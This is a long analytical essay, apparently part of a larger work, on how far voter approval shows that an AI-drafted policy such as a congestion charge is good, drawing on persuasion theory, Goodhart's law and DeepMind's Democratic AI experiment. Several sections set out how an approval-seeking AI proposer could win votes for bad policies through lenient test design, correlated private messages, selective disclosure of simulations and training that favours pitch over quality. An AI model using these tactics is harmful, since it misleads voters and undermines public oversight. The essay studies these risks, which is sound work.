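Averaged over the four starting points, the economist reaches a value of 75 and the driver about 69, so the economist is the better solver. But she gets stuck at B, and so would ten copies of her. If she and the driver take turns, they go from A to B to C to D, and they reach D from every other starting point too.

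Hong and Page assume that all solvers value designs the same way and never make a design worse. They also assume that every solver gets stuck at some design short of the best, but that another solver can always improve on it. They compare two equally large groups from a much bigger pool of solvers, one drawn at random and the other made up of the best performers. Under these conditions, the random group does better.

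In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) argued that the theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected. The published version allowed ties, so one solver might keep switching from one option to an equally good one while another switched back, and the group would never reach the best option. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but its conclusion then follows almost at once from the assumptions that the group always succeeds and that a single solver sometimes fails.

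The "group of the best" is in effect a single solver. Thompson, a mathematician, illustrates this with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. If we roll it 50 times, the resulting group almost certainly includes all six. If we roll it 10,000 times and keep the 50 best performers, we almost certainly get 50 copies of the same solver, which by assumption do no better than one. A city choosing a panel from real applicants can't clone any of them, so it can't use the theorem to decide whom to choose.

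Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which each solver looked for the highest of 2,000 points using its own three step lengths. Ten solvers drawn at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson got the same result, but teams she picked to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the typical random team. She attributed the random teams' advantage to randomness rather than diversity.

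Page replied that the counterexample with ties violates a condition stated in his book, that some solvers can always find something *better*. Romaniega checked the book and found a weaker condition, that some solvers can always *move*, which ties satisfy. The reply about randomness fared better. Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that Hong and Page had measured diversity badly, and that what counts is how many different methods the team covers. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, considers Thompson's criticism about randomness answered by Singer and by an earlier paper by Daniel Kuehn.

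Later simulations have favored diversity in some cases and ability in others, depending on the problem and on how many methods are available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which solvers can block one another's improvements. Under those conditions, the more able but less diverse group does better, and adding a solver can make the outcome worse.

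For someone trying to learn from a vote, a more important assumption is that everyone in the model recognises a better design on seeing it, and also recognises the best one. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* calls this an "oracle assumption" and argues that it underestimates how complex political problems are. The theorem therefore assumes the ability that a winning vote is supposed to demonstrate. If real voters had that ability, an AI system could put any charges on the ballot and the good ones would win unanimously.

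### When the only choices are yes and no

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem cannot apply to a referendum with two options. Suppose one option is good and the other bad. Someone must be able to move from the bad option to the good one, or the group would stay stuck. But that person also stays put when starting from the good option, so they always get the right answer, and the theorem assumes that nobody does. With only two options, there are no intermediate designs for people to pass on to one another.

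Diversity can still help people judge between two options, by widening the range of sources they use. Duijf simulated nine-member teams in which each member consulted five sources out of 13 or 17. The best individual judges tended to use the same few excellent sources, so a team of them knew little more than its best member. Diverse teams did better than these expert teams when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average. Expert teams did better when the average was 55% or 60%, because the extra sources that diverse teams used then included some that were little better than chance or worse.

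Duijf assumes that the sources err independently. If the leaflet, the city's website and most residents' chatbots all repeat the AI proposer's case, a diverse team has little independent information to pool, although its members may still interpret that case differently.

*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) treats a group as diverse when its members seldom follow the same opinion leader. In one example, 500,000 voters are each right 50.5% of the time. If they vote independently, the wrong option wins less than once in a trillion elections. If each voter has a 1% chance of following a leader who is no more accurate than the other voters, the wrong option wins about a quarter of the time.

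### When one system writes the proposal

Taking the search away from voters need not make the policy worse. An AI system might compare thousands of charges before proposing one, using methods as varied as Hong and Page's argument requires. That would be a good reason to have more confidence in the proposal before anyone votes. But it would not make voters better at telling a good charge from a bad one, so it would not raise the likelihood ratio of a win.

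*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use language models in democratic decisions. In one, GPT-4 wrote new statements meant to win more support than the participants' own, and 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali argue that approval alone can't show that such statements are a real advance, since they may be vague enough to hide disagreement. For example, a charge described as "fair to people who depend on their cars" could win over both commuters who expect an exemption and cyclists who expect none.

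In these arguments, democratic politics brings together knowledge scattered among many people and lets different kinds of knowledge correct one another. It also gives leaders room to offer ideas that go beyond what people already want. An accept-or-reject vote uses little of this. Suppose a nurse knows that the charge's proposed boundary runs between a hospital and its staff car park. She can express this on the ballot only by voting no, which looks the same as a no from someone who hates all taxes. She can write to the local paper, and if enough people read her letter, the vote may become a better test of the charge. But unless someone can amend the proposal, her letter can only help defeat it, not get the boundary moved.

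The system could ask residents for comments before it drafts anything. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models are good at summarising what many people say but worse at picking out rare but important points like the nurse's. When researchers used models to analyse public comments sent to an American government agency, the summaries often changed the meaning in small but significant ways. Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do much better. But better models won't remove the worry about vagueness, because a more skilful writer is also better at finding words that everyone can interpret as they like.

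Lazar and Manuali think that open debate usually produces enough proposals, and that compromise depends more on whose interests conflict than on the supply of ideas. If they are right, a city gains little variety by having an AI system draft its charge, and it may lose some by putting only that draft on the ballot.

### Trying a policy and correcting it

Elizabeth Anderson's account depends least on the vote. In "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006), she takes up John Dewey's idea that a democracy learns by experiment. It adopts a policy, people live with the results, and they use elections, protests and the press to report what went wrong. One of her examples is village forestry groups in India and Nepal that largely excluded women. Women gathered much of the firewood and fodder, so the groups made rules about the forest without the people who knew it best.

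On this view, a first win mainly starts the experiment. Stockholm ran its trial before the referendum, so its voters were partly judging results. In Kingsland the correction came after the vote, and people could see that a fee was wrong without knowing who or what had written the ordinance.

Later correction can therefore supply evidence that the original vote did not. Suppose an AI proposer is so persuasive that 95% of its good policies and 90% of its bad ones pass, and voters later repeal 10% of the good policies that passed and 60% of the bad ones. Passing has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, while surviving has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. Together they give a ratio of about 2.4, which raises an observer's probability that the policy is good from 50% to about 70%. Almost all of that increase comes from the policy's survival.

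The repeal rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the policy. Drivers notice a congestion charge every morning, but a change to pension rules may take thirty years to hurt anyone, and by then it may be impossible to undo. Voters also forget, and they blame governments for things governments didn't cause. Even in Stockholm, support for the charge rose by far more than beliefs about its effects changed, so a policy can survive because people have got used to it. If the city asks the system that designed the charge to report on its results, the proposer influences the later evidence too.

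## What theory predicts when the proposer seeks approval

A proposer that controls the evidence can win votes without making a false statement, by choosing what voters find out. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In their models, the proposer still gets bad policies passed even though voters know what it wants and how it produces its evidence, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### A test designed to be passed

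*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the theory with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The same numbers work for a policy vote. Suppose an AI system drafts congestion charges for many cities, and 30% of its drafts are good. Voters approve a charge if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, so without further evidence they would reject every draft. The system's goal is to get as many charges approved as possible. Before each vote, it can run a test, such as a pilot scheme or a traffic simulation. It chooses the test's design, which voters know, and must publish the result.

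A perfectly accurate test would pass only the good charges, so 30% would win. The system can double that share with a test that passes every good charge and some bad ones. Out of 100 charges, the 30 good ones would pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. Voters would know that a charge that passed was as likely to be bad as good, but those odds are enough for them to vote yes, so all 60 would win.

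The system can't improve on this. If it passed a 31st bad charge, only 30 of the 61 passes would be good, and voters would reject all 61. If it failed a good charge, it would lose a vote it would have won and make its passes less credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, an optimal persuader never loses a vote it deserved to win, and it adds undeserved wins until the voters are only just willing to approve.

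The quality of winning proposals therefore depends on how demanding the voters are. In each row below, 30% of proposals are good and the proposer has designed its best test for that row's threshold.

| Confidence voters require | Bad proposals that win | All proposals that win | Winners that are good | Likelihood ratio of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 2.3 |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 75% | 7 |
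| 90% | 5% | 33% | 90% | 21 |

The test has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, but it makes the voters in the first row no more accurate. If they rejected every charge unseen, they would be right 70 times in 100. If they follow the test, they approve 30 good charges and reject 40 bad ones, so they are again right 70 times in 100.

A win is even weaker evidence when the proposer has a better record. If 60% of the system's drafts were good, voters with a 50% threshold would approve every draft without a test. The system would have no reason to run one, and the likelihood ratio of a win would be 1.

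In theory, voters can do better when the same system advises them on many measures at once, but only if the measures are related. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The user wants to answer correctly, and the AI wants as many yeses as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the AI's best strategy leaves the user right exactly as often as she would be with no advice. If they are related, advice about one reveals something about the others, so the AI may be unable to hold all her beliefs at the threshold for answering yes. Its advice can then improve her score, but by at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Someone who would have got seven measures out of ten right on her own could average at most 8.5 with the advice.

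All of this assumes that the proposer can't hide or alter a result. A system that could relabel its failures would report a pass every time, and rational voters would ignore its reports. So the proposer needs a way to commit to reporting whatever result it gets. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that deploying a language model provides this commitment, because the developer fixes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone could then ask the model about policies of known quality and count how often it endorses bad ones.

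Few voters will do that. If they believe a test is accurate when it actually passes everything, all 100 charges win, including 70 bad ones. The thresholds in the table are guaranteed only for voters who know how lenient the test is.

### Majorities built on different hopes

So far the voters have agreed about what makes a charge good. When they disagree, the proposer has more room. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters, which can be retold with three districts. A congestion charge will pay for one metro station, and each district is equally likely to get it. These are the gains and losses compared with having no charge:

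| Station goes to | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| East | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| South | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Each district expects to lose 0.3, so with no further information all three vote no. If the city announced where the station would go, the two losing districts would still vote the charge down. But the proposer can commission a study that rules out only one district. If it rules out the South, the North and the East each have an even chance of getting the station, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes yes. The charge passes two to one whichever district the study rules out. Averaged over the study's possible results, every district is worse off than it would have been without the study.

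Alonso and Câmara prove a general version. Under simple majority rule, evidence designed by someone who only wants approval never leaves a majority better off than no evidence. If a majority did gain, the proposer could make the test more lenient and win more often. A majority is strictly worse off when the proposer can maximize its chance of approval only by using different test results to win over different coalitions, as with the three districts.

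This can happen even among voters who would all agree if they knew everything. Suppose everyone would reject a charge that either jammed the ring road or emptied the shops, but commuters worry more about the road and shopkeepers more about the shops. The proposer can design a study that sometimes reassures the commuters and sometimes the shopkeepers, so that whichever group it reassures votes the charge through.

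Requiring more than a simple majority can help. Under a unanimity rule the metro charge fails, because the three districts' gains and losses always add to −0.9, so at least one district must expect a loss. Under a stricter rule, the proposer must also offer better evidence. Suppose half the voters approve at 50% confidence, but winning two-thirds requires convincing people who need 75%. A two-thirds rule then moves the proposer from the first row of the earlier table to the second. Alonso and Câmara show that if voters rank the possible outcomes in the same order, and would reject the proposal without further evidence, a majority of them does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. If the voters would also agree once fully informed, unanimity is best for all of them.

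In their model the proposer can run a perfectly accurate test for free, so a higher voting threshold doesn't necessarily defeat a proposal that everyone would want if they knew the facts. Real pilots and simulations are noisy, so a two-thirds rule would also stop some good charges, and a unanimity rule would let one stubborn district stop all of them.

Voters could also keep simple majority rule and threaten to reject any proposal without a fully informative test. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would carry out this threat, because most would want to approve the charge once a very good but imperfect test had supported it.

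### Private messages and tied votes

Everyone in these examples sees the same evidence. Voters with separate evidence of their own ought to be safer, and a modern version of the jury theorem by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1997) supports this. In their model, voters can have different preferences and vote strategically, but the majority in a large election still chooses as it would if everyone knew the truth.

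*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) adds a persuader to that model. A public leaflet achieves nothing, because the voters' independent evidence outweighs it. Private messages that are independent of one another also achieve nothing. But correlated private messages let the persuader bring about any outcome it likes, even the wrong choice every time, with a probability close to 1. This holds in *some* equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting in which nobody would do better by voting differently while the others vote as before.

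The trick depends on how voters reason about ties. A single ballot changes the result only if the other votes are evenly split, so a strategic voter asks what would probably be true in that case and votes accordingly. Suppose the persuader announces that nearly always, every voter will privately receive a truthful message about the charge, either "good" or "bad". Occasionally, almost everyone will receive an empty message instead, and a few will receive the opposite of the truth.

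When all voters receive the same message, most of them vote the same way and the result is lopsided. When most receive an empty message, they rely on their own evidence and the result is closer. A tie therefore suggests that this is one of the rare occasions when most messages are empty and "good" means bad. A voter who receives "good" knows that her vote matters only in a tie, so she votes no. But nearly always the message is true and everyone else has received it too, so a good charge loses. By the same reasoning, a bad charge wins. The likelihood ratio of a win is then close to zero.

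Heese and Lauermann show that the plan works without detailed knowledge of the voters and with almost no power to commit to it. They also calculate that a persuader could get just 11 voters to elect a fixed option with 93% probability. With 199 voters, manipulation still succeeds almost every time if 40% of them ignore ties and vote only on what they know.

A real referendum is unlikely to go like this. Few people in a city of 100,000 voters think about tied votes, and someone who hears from a trusted source that a charge is good is unlikely to conclude that it is bad. The same messages also permit an equilibrium in which the better option wins. Heese and Lauermann argue that the manipulated equilibrium is in some ways more robust, but they don't show that voters would end up there. Their result is better read as a limit on the jury theorem, because it shows that independent private evidence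 doesn't guarantee a good outcome if voters may also be receiving messages that an observer doesn't know about.

Persuasion by private message can also work on voters who never consider whether their vote might break a tie. In *Social Media and Democracy*, Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022) start with voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, so the majority in a large electorate would almost certainly be right. A social media platform then sends each voter a private message. If the charge is good, everyone hears that it is good. If it is bad, 30% hear the truth and 70% hear that it is good. The voters know this rule. A voter whose own evidence was against the charge, but who hears that it is good, works out that it is 54% likely to be good and votes yes. The charge therefore wins whether it is good or bad, with every vote if it is good and about 70% if it is bad.

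The size of the win is then evidence of whether the charge is good, but the win itself is not. An observer who knew the platform's rule could tell a good charge from a bad one by checking whether the yes vote was nearer 100% or 70%, but one who didn't would probably take 70% for a strong endorsement.

Better-informed voters are harder to sway this way. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that no such scheme can guarantee the platform's favoured result if each voter's own competence is above about 0.71. Between 0.67 and 0.71, the platform can succeed only with messages that are wrong more often *against* its favoured option than for it, which would make the bias hard to spot. These schemes depend on sending voters different messages, which a chatbot that answers each resident separately could do but a printed leaflet can't.

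### Rivals and checkable facts

Most campaigns have an opposition, and in theory an opponent can completely undo a persuader's work. Half of the 60 charges that passed the AI system's test are good. An opponent who wants as many defeats as possible could run a further test that proves one charge good and reveals nothing else about the other 59. Only 29 of those (49%) are good, so voters reject all 59.

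The proposer would have to answer with more evidence of its own. Whenever voters are unsure about a charge, one side can gain by running another test, so the testing stops only when voters are certain about every charge. They then approve the 30 good charges and reject the 70 bad ones, even though neither advocate cares about the truth.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. It reliably brings out at least as much information as collusion would only if, roughly, each side has tests that let it add to whatever the others reveal, up to anything they could have revealed together. A residents' association that can't run the city's traffic model doesn't meet that condition, because it can't match the proposer's evidence.

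Some laboratory evidence suggests that competition helps. In the experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that a single persuader used a noisy test and the other player followed its recommendations, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. Two competing persuaders revealed more in total.

*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models competition between proposals, in which each rival discloses evidence about the quality of its own proposal. Rivals disclose more as more of them compete, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. A referendum usually has one proposal on the ballot, so it usually lacks this kind of competition.

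Rival AI advisers might help voters even if none of them shares the voters' goals. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every model favours effective treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. Averaging the models' goals cancels these biases and leaves only the doctor's goal. Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's, competition can serve her about as well as an adviser who shared her goals entirely. One version of the proof assumes she knows how each adviser behaves and makes the best possible use of them all. Another assumes she tries them all and then relies on the best one.

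The averaging condition may hold quite often. The same researchers used opinion surveys and found that a mixture of language models' answers matched individual people better than any single model's answers did. But averaging removes only the biases that differ between advisers. If every model has learned to favour policies that sound agreeable, any mixture of them will too.

Voters can also learn the truth from facts they can check, according to an argument that goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose the proposer has a forecast of how much a charge will cut traffic, and it can withhold the forecast but can't falsify it. If the forecast is a 30% cut, the proposer publishes it. Voters who see no forecast then assume it is lower than 30%, so a proposer with a forecast of 20% does better to publish too. The same reasoning applies to each lower forecast, until voters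 assume that a withheld forecast is the worst possible one.

This works only if voters know that the forecast exists and hold it against the proposer if it isn't published. An AI system could run a thousand simulations and publish the ten most flattering. Outsiders wouldn't know what to ask for unless the rules required the system to register every run in advance.

### Choosing the most popular of 100 drafts

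The proposers in these models have a plan. A city can end up with a persuasive proposal even if nobody planned one, simply by picking whatever does best in a poll. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 congestion charges, each with its own leaflet. The city tries them out on a panel of residents and puts the most popular one on the ballot. A simple model splits each draft's approval into two parts:

approval = Q + S

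Q is the draft's quality and S is the strength of its pitch, both measured in points of approval relative to the average draft. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If a draft's approval is above average by some amount, the expected share of that gain that comes from quality is

quality share = var(Q) ÷ (var(Q) + var(S))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and pitch strength a standard deviation of 2, the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or one-fifth. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Approval here has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so the most popular draft is about 5.6 points above average. About 1.1 of those points are quality and 4.5 are pitch.

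The split depends on how much pitches vary. In the table, quality always has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of pitch strength | Quality share | Quality gained | Pitch strength gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.6 | 9.7 |

Choosing by popularity still tends to improve quality, even in the bottom row, where pitch has a standard deviation of 2. There, the most popular of the 100 drafts is better than the average draft about nine times in ten. Searching more drafts also helps. The most popular of 10,000 is about 1.7 points above average in quality and 6.9 points above average in pitch.

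But voters in the referendum choose between the draft and the status quo, and a draft that is better than the average draft may still be worse than the status quo. Suppose the status quo has a quality of 2 points and nobody campaigns for it, so its approval is also 2. The chosen draft, with an approval of about 5.6, is almost certain to win, but its quality is above 2 only about 17% of the time.

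That is still much better than a draft chosen at random, which would beat the status quo on quality about 2% of the time. All of the improvement comes from the panel, though. Once an observer knows how the city chose the draft, the referendum win is no further evidence of the draft's quality and has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the draft would have won whether or not it was better than the status quo. If the city had put a randomly chosen draft on the ballot, a win would have had a likelihood ratio of about 3.

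The loss of quality here is a mild form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form "regressional" and compares it to picking basketball players by height alone. In principle, an observer who knows the variances of quality and pitch strength can easily correct for it by multiplying the winner's approval by one-fifth, which gives the right estimate of its quality. But nobody publishes the variance of pitch strength, and polls of the finished drafts record only the two combined.

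### When one pitch is far stronger than the rest

Extremely strong pitches are very rare if persuasiveness follows a normal distribution. Some distributions have heavier tails, meaning that values far from the average are much more common. For example, most leaflets might be about equally persuasive, while one in a hundred has a slogan that everyone repeats.

Suppose each draft in the last example has a 1% chance of containing a slogan worth 20 extra points. If exactly one draft has such a slogan, it wins whatever its quality, so its expected quality is no higher than that of a draft picked at random. Averaged over all the possibilities, the most popular of 100 drafts is about 0.5 points better in quality than a random draft. The most popular of just 10 is about 0.6 points better, because a group of 10 seldom contains a slogan.

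If policy quality and the persuasiveness of the pitch are both normally distributed, very high approval most likely comes from above-average quality and an above-average pitch, each contributing in proportion to its variance. If only persuasiveness has a heavy tail, very high approval most likely comes from an extremely persuasive pitch for a policy of ordinary quality. In that case, higher approval for the winner should make an observer more confident that the pitch was exceptional and give them less reason to think the policy was.

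*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the real goal is distributed. If the gap is normally distributed, the measure and the goal become less correlated as the measure rises, but only slowly. If the gap follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the correlation can become negative, and it may then be important to stop optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

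Q and S were independent in the example, so as the pitch increasingly determines which draft wins, expected quality falls back towards that of the average draft and no lower. It could fall lower if the strongest pitches tended to go with the worst policies, such as a charge sold with a promise of free buses the city can't afford. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They found that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect if both the goal and the gap have light tails. With a heavy-tailed gap, they give an example in which over-optimisation occurs.

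Whether policy pitches have heavy tails is an empirical question. Vote shares can't exceed 100%, which limits how much any slogan can add. But people pass striking messages on to one another, and *On Goodhart's law* suggests that this kind of feedback between an algorithm and its users might produce heavy tails.

### What training finds cheapest

Unlike picking the best of 100 finished drafts, training changes the system that wrote them, so its next drafts resemble the ones that scored well. How much of the improvement goes into quality depends on how hard quality is to improve compared with pitch. Suppose that each further point of approval from either one takes more effort than the last, and that raising quality by any amount takes four times as much effort as raising pitch by the same amount. The way to gain five points with the least effort is to add one point of quality and four of pitch,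 the same split as among the 100 drafts. If the effort per point didn't rise, every point would come from pitch.

For a language model, effort means training examples and changes to its behaviour. Training usually penalises a model for moving far from its starting version, so it favours the changes that earn the most reward for the least movement. Clearer headings and a warmer tone are much smaller changes than learning to predict how a charge will affect delivery firms, an improvement raters may not notice. No city adopts the charge during training, so a better policy earns more reward only if the raters can tell from the text that it is better. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) report that reinforcement learning made even a small language model much better at persuading another model.

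In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that this imbalance applies to machine learning in general. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts how Bob will respond. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because that depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants, which can't be measured quickly. The helper has to understand the problem instead. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it lets people try enormous numbers of strategies for any goal they can measure quickly.

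Christiano gives laws as one example. Legislators may optimise them to look as if they solve real problems, and eventually this may work by making problems harder for people to see. In an earlier piece, which the researcher Carl Shulman quotes in the comments, Christiano explains that appearances are an easier target because there are far fewer constraints on what a camera shows than on what the world is like. In policy, similarly, a leaflet about a congestion charge has to satisfy its readers, while the charge itself also has to work with the road layout, the bus timetable and the city's budget.

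Shulman is less worried that people will get stuck with systems like these. He thinks anyone with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and to reverse most of the manipulation. Christiano expects people will probably avoid catastrophe. He also thinks most plausible ways of tampering with what people see would leave early signs that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. If so, how easily an AI can manipulate people depends on how good the checks are.

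### When good policy is the cheaper route

The selection model does not require pitch to vary more than quality. If the standard deviations were swapped, to 2 for quality and 1 for pitch, the most popular of 100 drafts would gain 4.5 points of quality and only 1.1 of pitch. Similarly, a system trained where good policy is easy to produce and persuasion is hard would learn to write better policies.

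Stockholm's voters were closer to that situation than most because they had seen the charge at work before the referendum. People who drove there every day would have noticed if it had failed, whatever the leaflets said. An AI system that had to win a vote after such a trial would gain more from putting the charge's boundary in the right place than from improving its slogans. The same is true of a campaign in which opponents catch false claims and voters punish them.

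A city could also make pitches more alike by having an independent office describe every draft in the same plain format. If the descriptions were equally persuasive, the standard deviation of pitch strength would be zero and, in the model, every point of extra approval would be a point of quality. But a standard format can't remove every advantage unrelated to quality. A charge that starts low and doubles after three years may attract votes because people pay less attention to distant costs, and even a neutral description would have to include that schedule.

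Pitches may also become more alike without any such rule. If AI systems made every leaflet about as persuasive as a leaflet can be, the remaining differences in approval would come mostly from the policies. Popularity would then be a better guide for choosing among the drafts, but approval of all of them would rise. A charge, good or bad, would be more likely to win a referendum against a status quo that nobody was promoting.

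## AI proposals put to a vote without an advocate

Even a neutral description leaves voters to imagine what a policy would be like. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used no descriptions in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained a system to design a policy that people would vote for. Other people then lived under that policy and a rival one, and voted for the one they preferred without hearing anyone argue for either.

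### The investment game

The policy was a rule for sharing money in a four-player game. In every round, one player receives ten coins and the other three each receive the same smaller number. In some groups, all four receive ten. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule divides it among the players. A game lasts ten rounds, and the coins are worth real money.

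Koster and colleagues compared three familiar rules. Strict equality gives every player a quarter of the fund. A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. A liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's share on the fraction of their coins they put in, so someone who gives two coins out of two receives as much as someone who gives ten out of ten.

Suppose the richer player contributes five of ten coins, while the others have two coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

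| Rule | Richer player, who put in 5 | Each poorer player, who put in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under strict equality, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put into the fund, so they earn more by keeping their coins and sharing in what others contribute. Contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the inequality they started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, while the richer player, who could lose money by contributing, never learned to give more.

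### Training on simulated voters

Training the system on live voters would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers built simulated ones. They took records from about 4,000 earlier participants and trained neural networks to predict how much a person would contribute next. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they received. The simulated players voted accordingly:

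P(vote for A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 × gap))

Here the gap is a player's total relative payout under rule A minus their total under rule B. The formula has the same mathematical form as the one used to turn ratings into a chatbot's reward model.

Another network, the proposer, took the players' coins and contributions as input in each round and set each player's share of the fund. It was trained by reinforcement learning to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among hand-made rules. Training took 10,000 updates, each using 2,048 simulated votes. The researchers then tested the trained network on people, added the new games to their data and trained again.

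The resulting rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it also returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The system reduced inequality and punished free riders because doing so won votes, not because anyone had told it to.

### How people voted

New groups of four played ten rounds under each of two rules. The rules appeared on screen as "referee A" and "referee B", each with a colour and a symbol. Players had to work out from their payouts how each rule worked, and they didn't know that an AI had designed one of them. They then voted on which to play again for money. A rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

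| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The four players in each group had been through the same games, so their votes were not independent. The researchers accounted for this in their statistics, and chance still could not plausibly explain any of the five leads.

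The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), reports that the AI won 63.3% of the votes against them. The human referees didn't give poorer players enough credit for contributing generously from the little they had. The researchers slowed the AI's decisions to a human pace so that it couldn't win votes by being quick.

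The "rational" rule was trained the same way, except that its simulated players adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started out unequal, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the majority that the rule favoured. Players who had only heard the rule described might have voted for it because it favoured them, without foreseeing this result.

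The AI's rule had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian one under the greatest inequality. Across the two most unequal conditions it got 47.4% of the votes. The earlier version of the paper breaks the result down further and also gives the simulated players' votes:

| Coins for each poorer player | Simulated votes for the AI's rule over the liberal egalitarian rule | Real votes |
|---|---|---|
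| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulation predicted a narrow win every time, but the results with real players ranged from a clear win to a minority of the votes. A city that tested its congestion charge only on simulated residents could also underestimate how much the vote might vary, even if the simulation was right about the overall winner.

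### What the players' votes were evidence of

Researchers can also judge the rules without using the votes. A group ends with the coins it received if nobody contributes, and with 1.6 times as many if everyone contributes everything, so researchers can measure how much of the possible gain each rule delivered and how unequally the players shared it. The AI was not trained directly on either measure. Koster and colleagues report that its winning rule struck a favourable balance between total earnings and equality compared with its rivals, and produced higher group earnings than the "rational" rule.

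How well it did depends on how much weight each standard gets. Someone who cared only about total earnings could defend the libertarian rule, because under that rule each player does best by contributing everything. But if everyone does so, a player who started with five times as much as the others still has five times as much at the end.

An AI trained directly on a standard such as productivity multiplied by equality can choose a policy that voters would probably reject. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) discuss the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise that product. It chose rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which they think are unlikely to be politically acceptable. Voters might also have good reason to distrust the system's estimate of the benefits, because it came from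 simulated workers.

Players in the investment game voted mostly in their own interest. In a survey after the vote, the best predictor of a person's choice was which referee they thought would be better for them individually, although their views on fairness and on the group's earnings also mattered. The result is therefore strong evidence of which rule these players preferred once they had tried both, but less direct evidence of what is just or what is good for the group.

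Persuasion had very little effect on the vote. The system could output only four numbers, the players' shares of the fund, so it couldn't flatter anyone or make promises. Players saw both rules on the same screens. This is close to the case in the last section's selection model where pitches don't vary, so any extra approval has to come from the policy. A bad rule could have won only by treating most voters well for ten rounds while doing harm they didn't notice or didn't mind.

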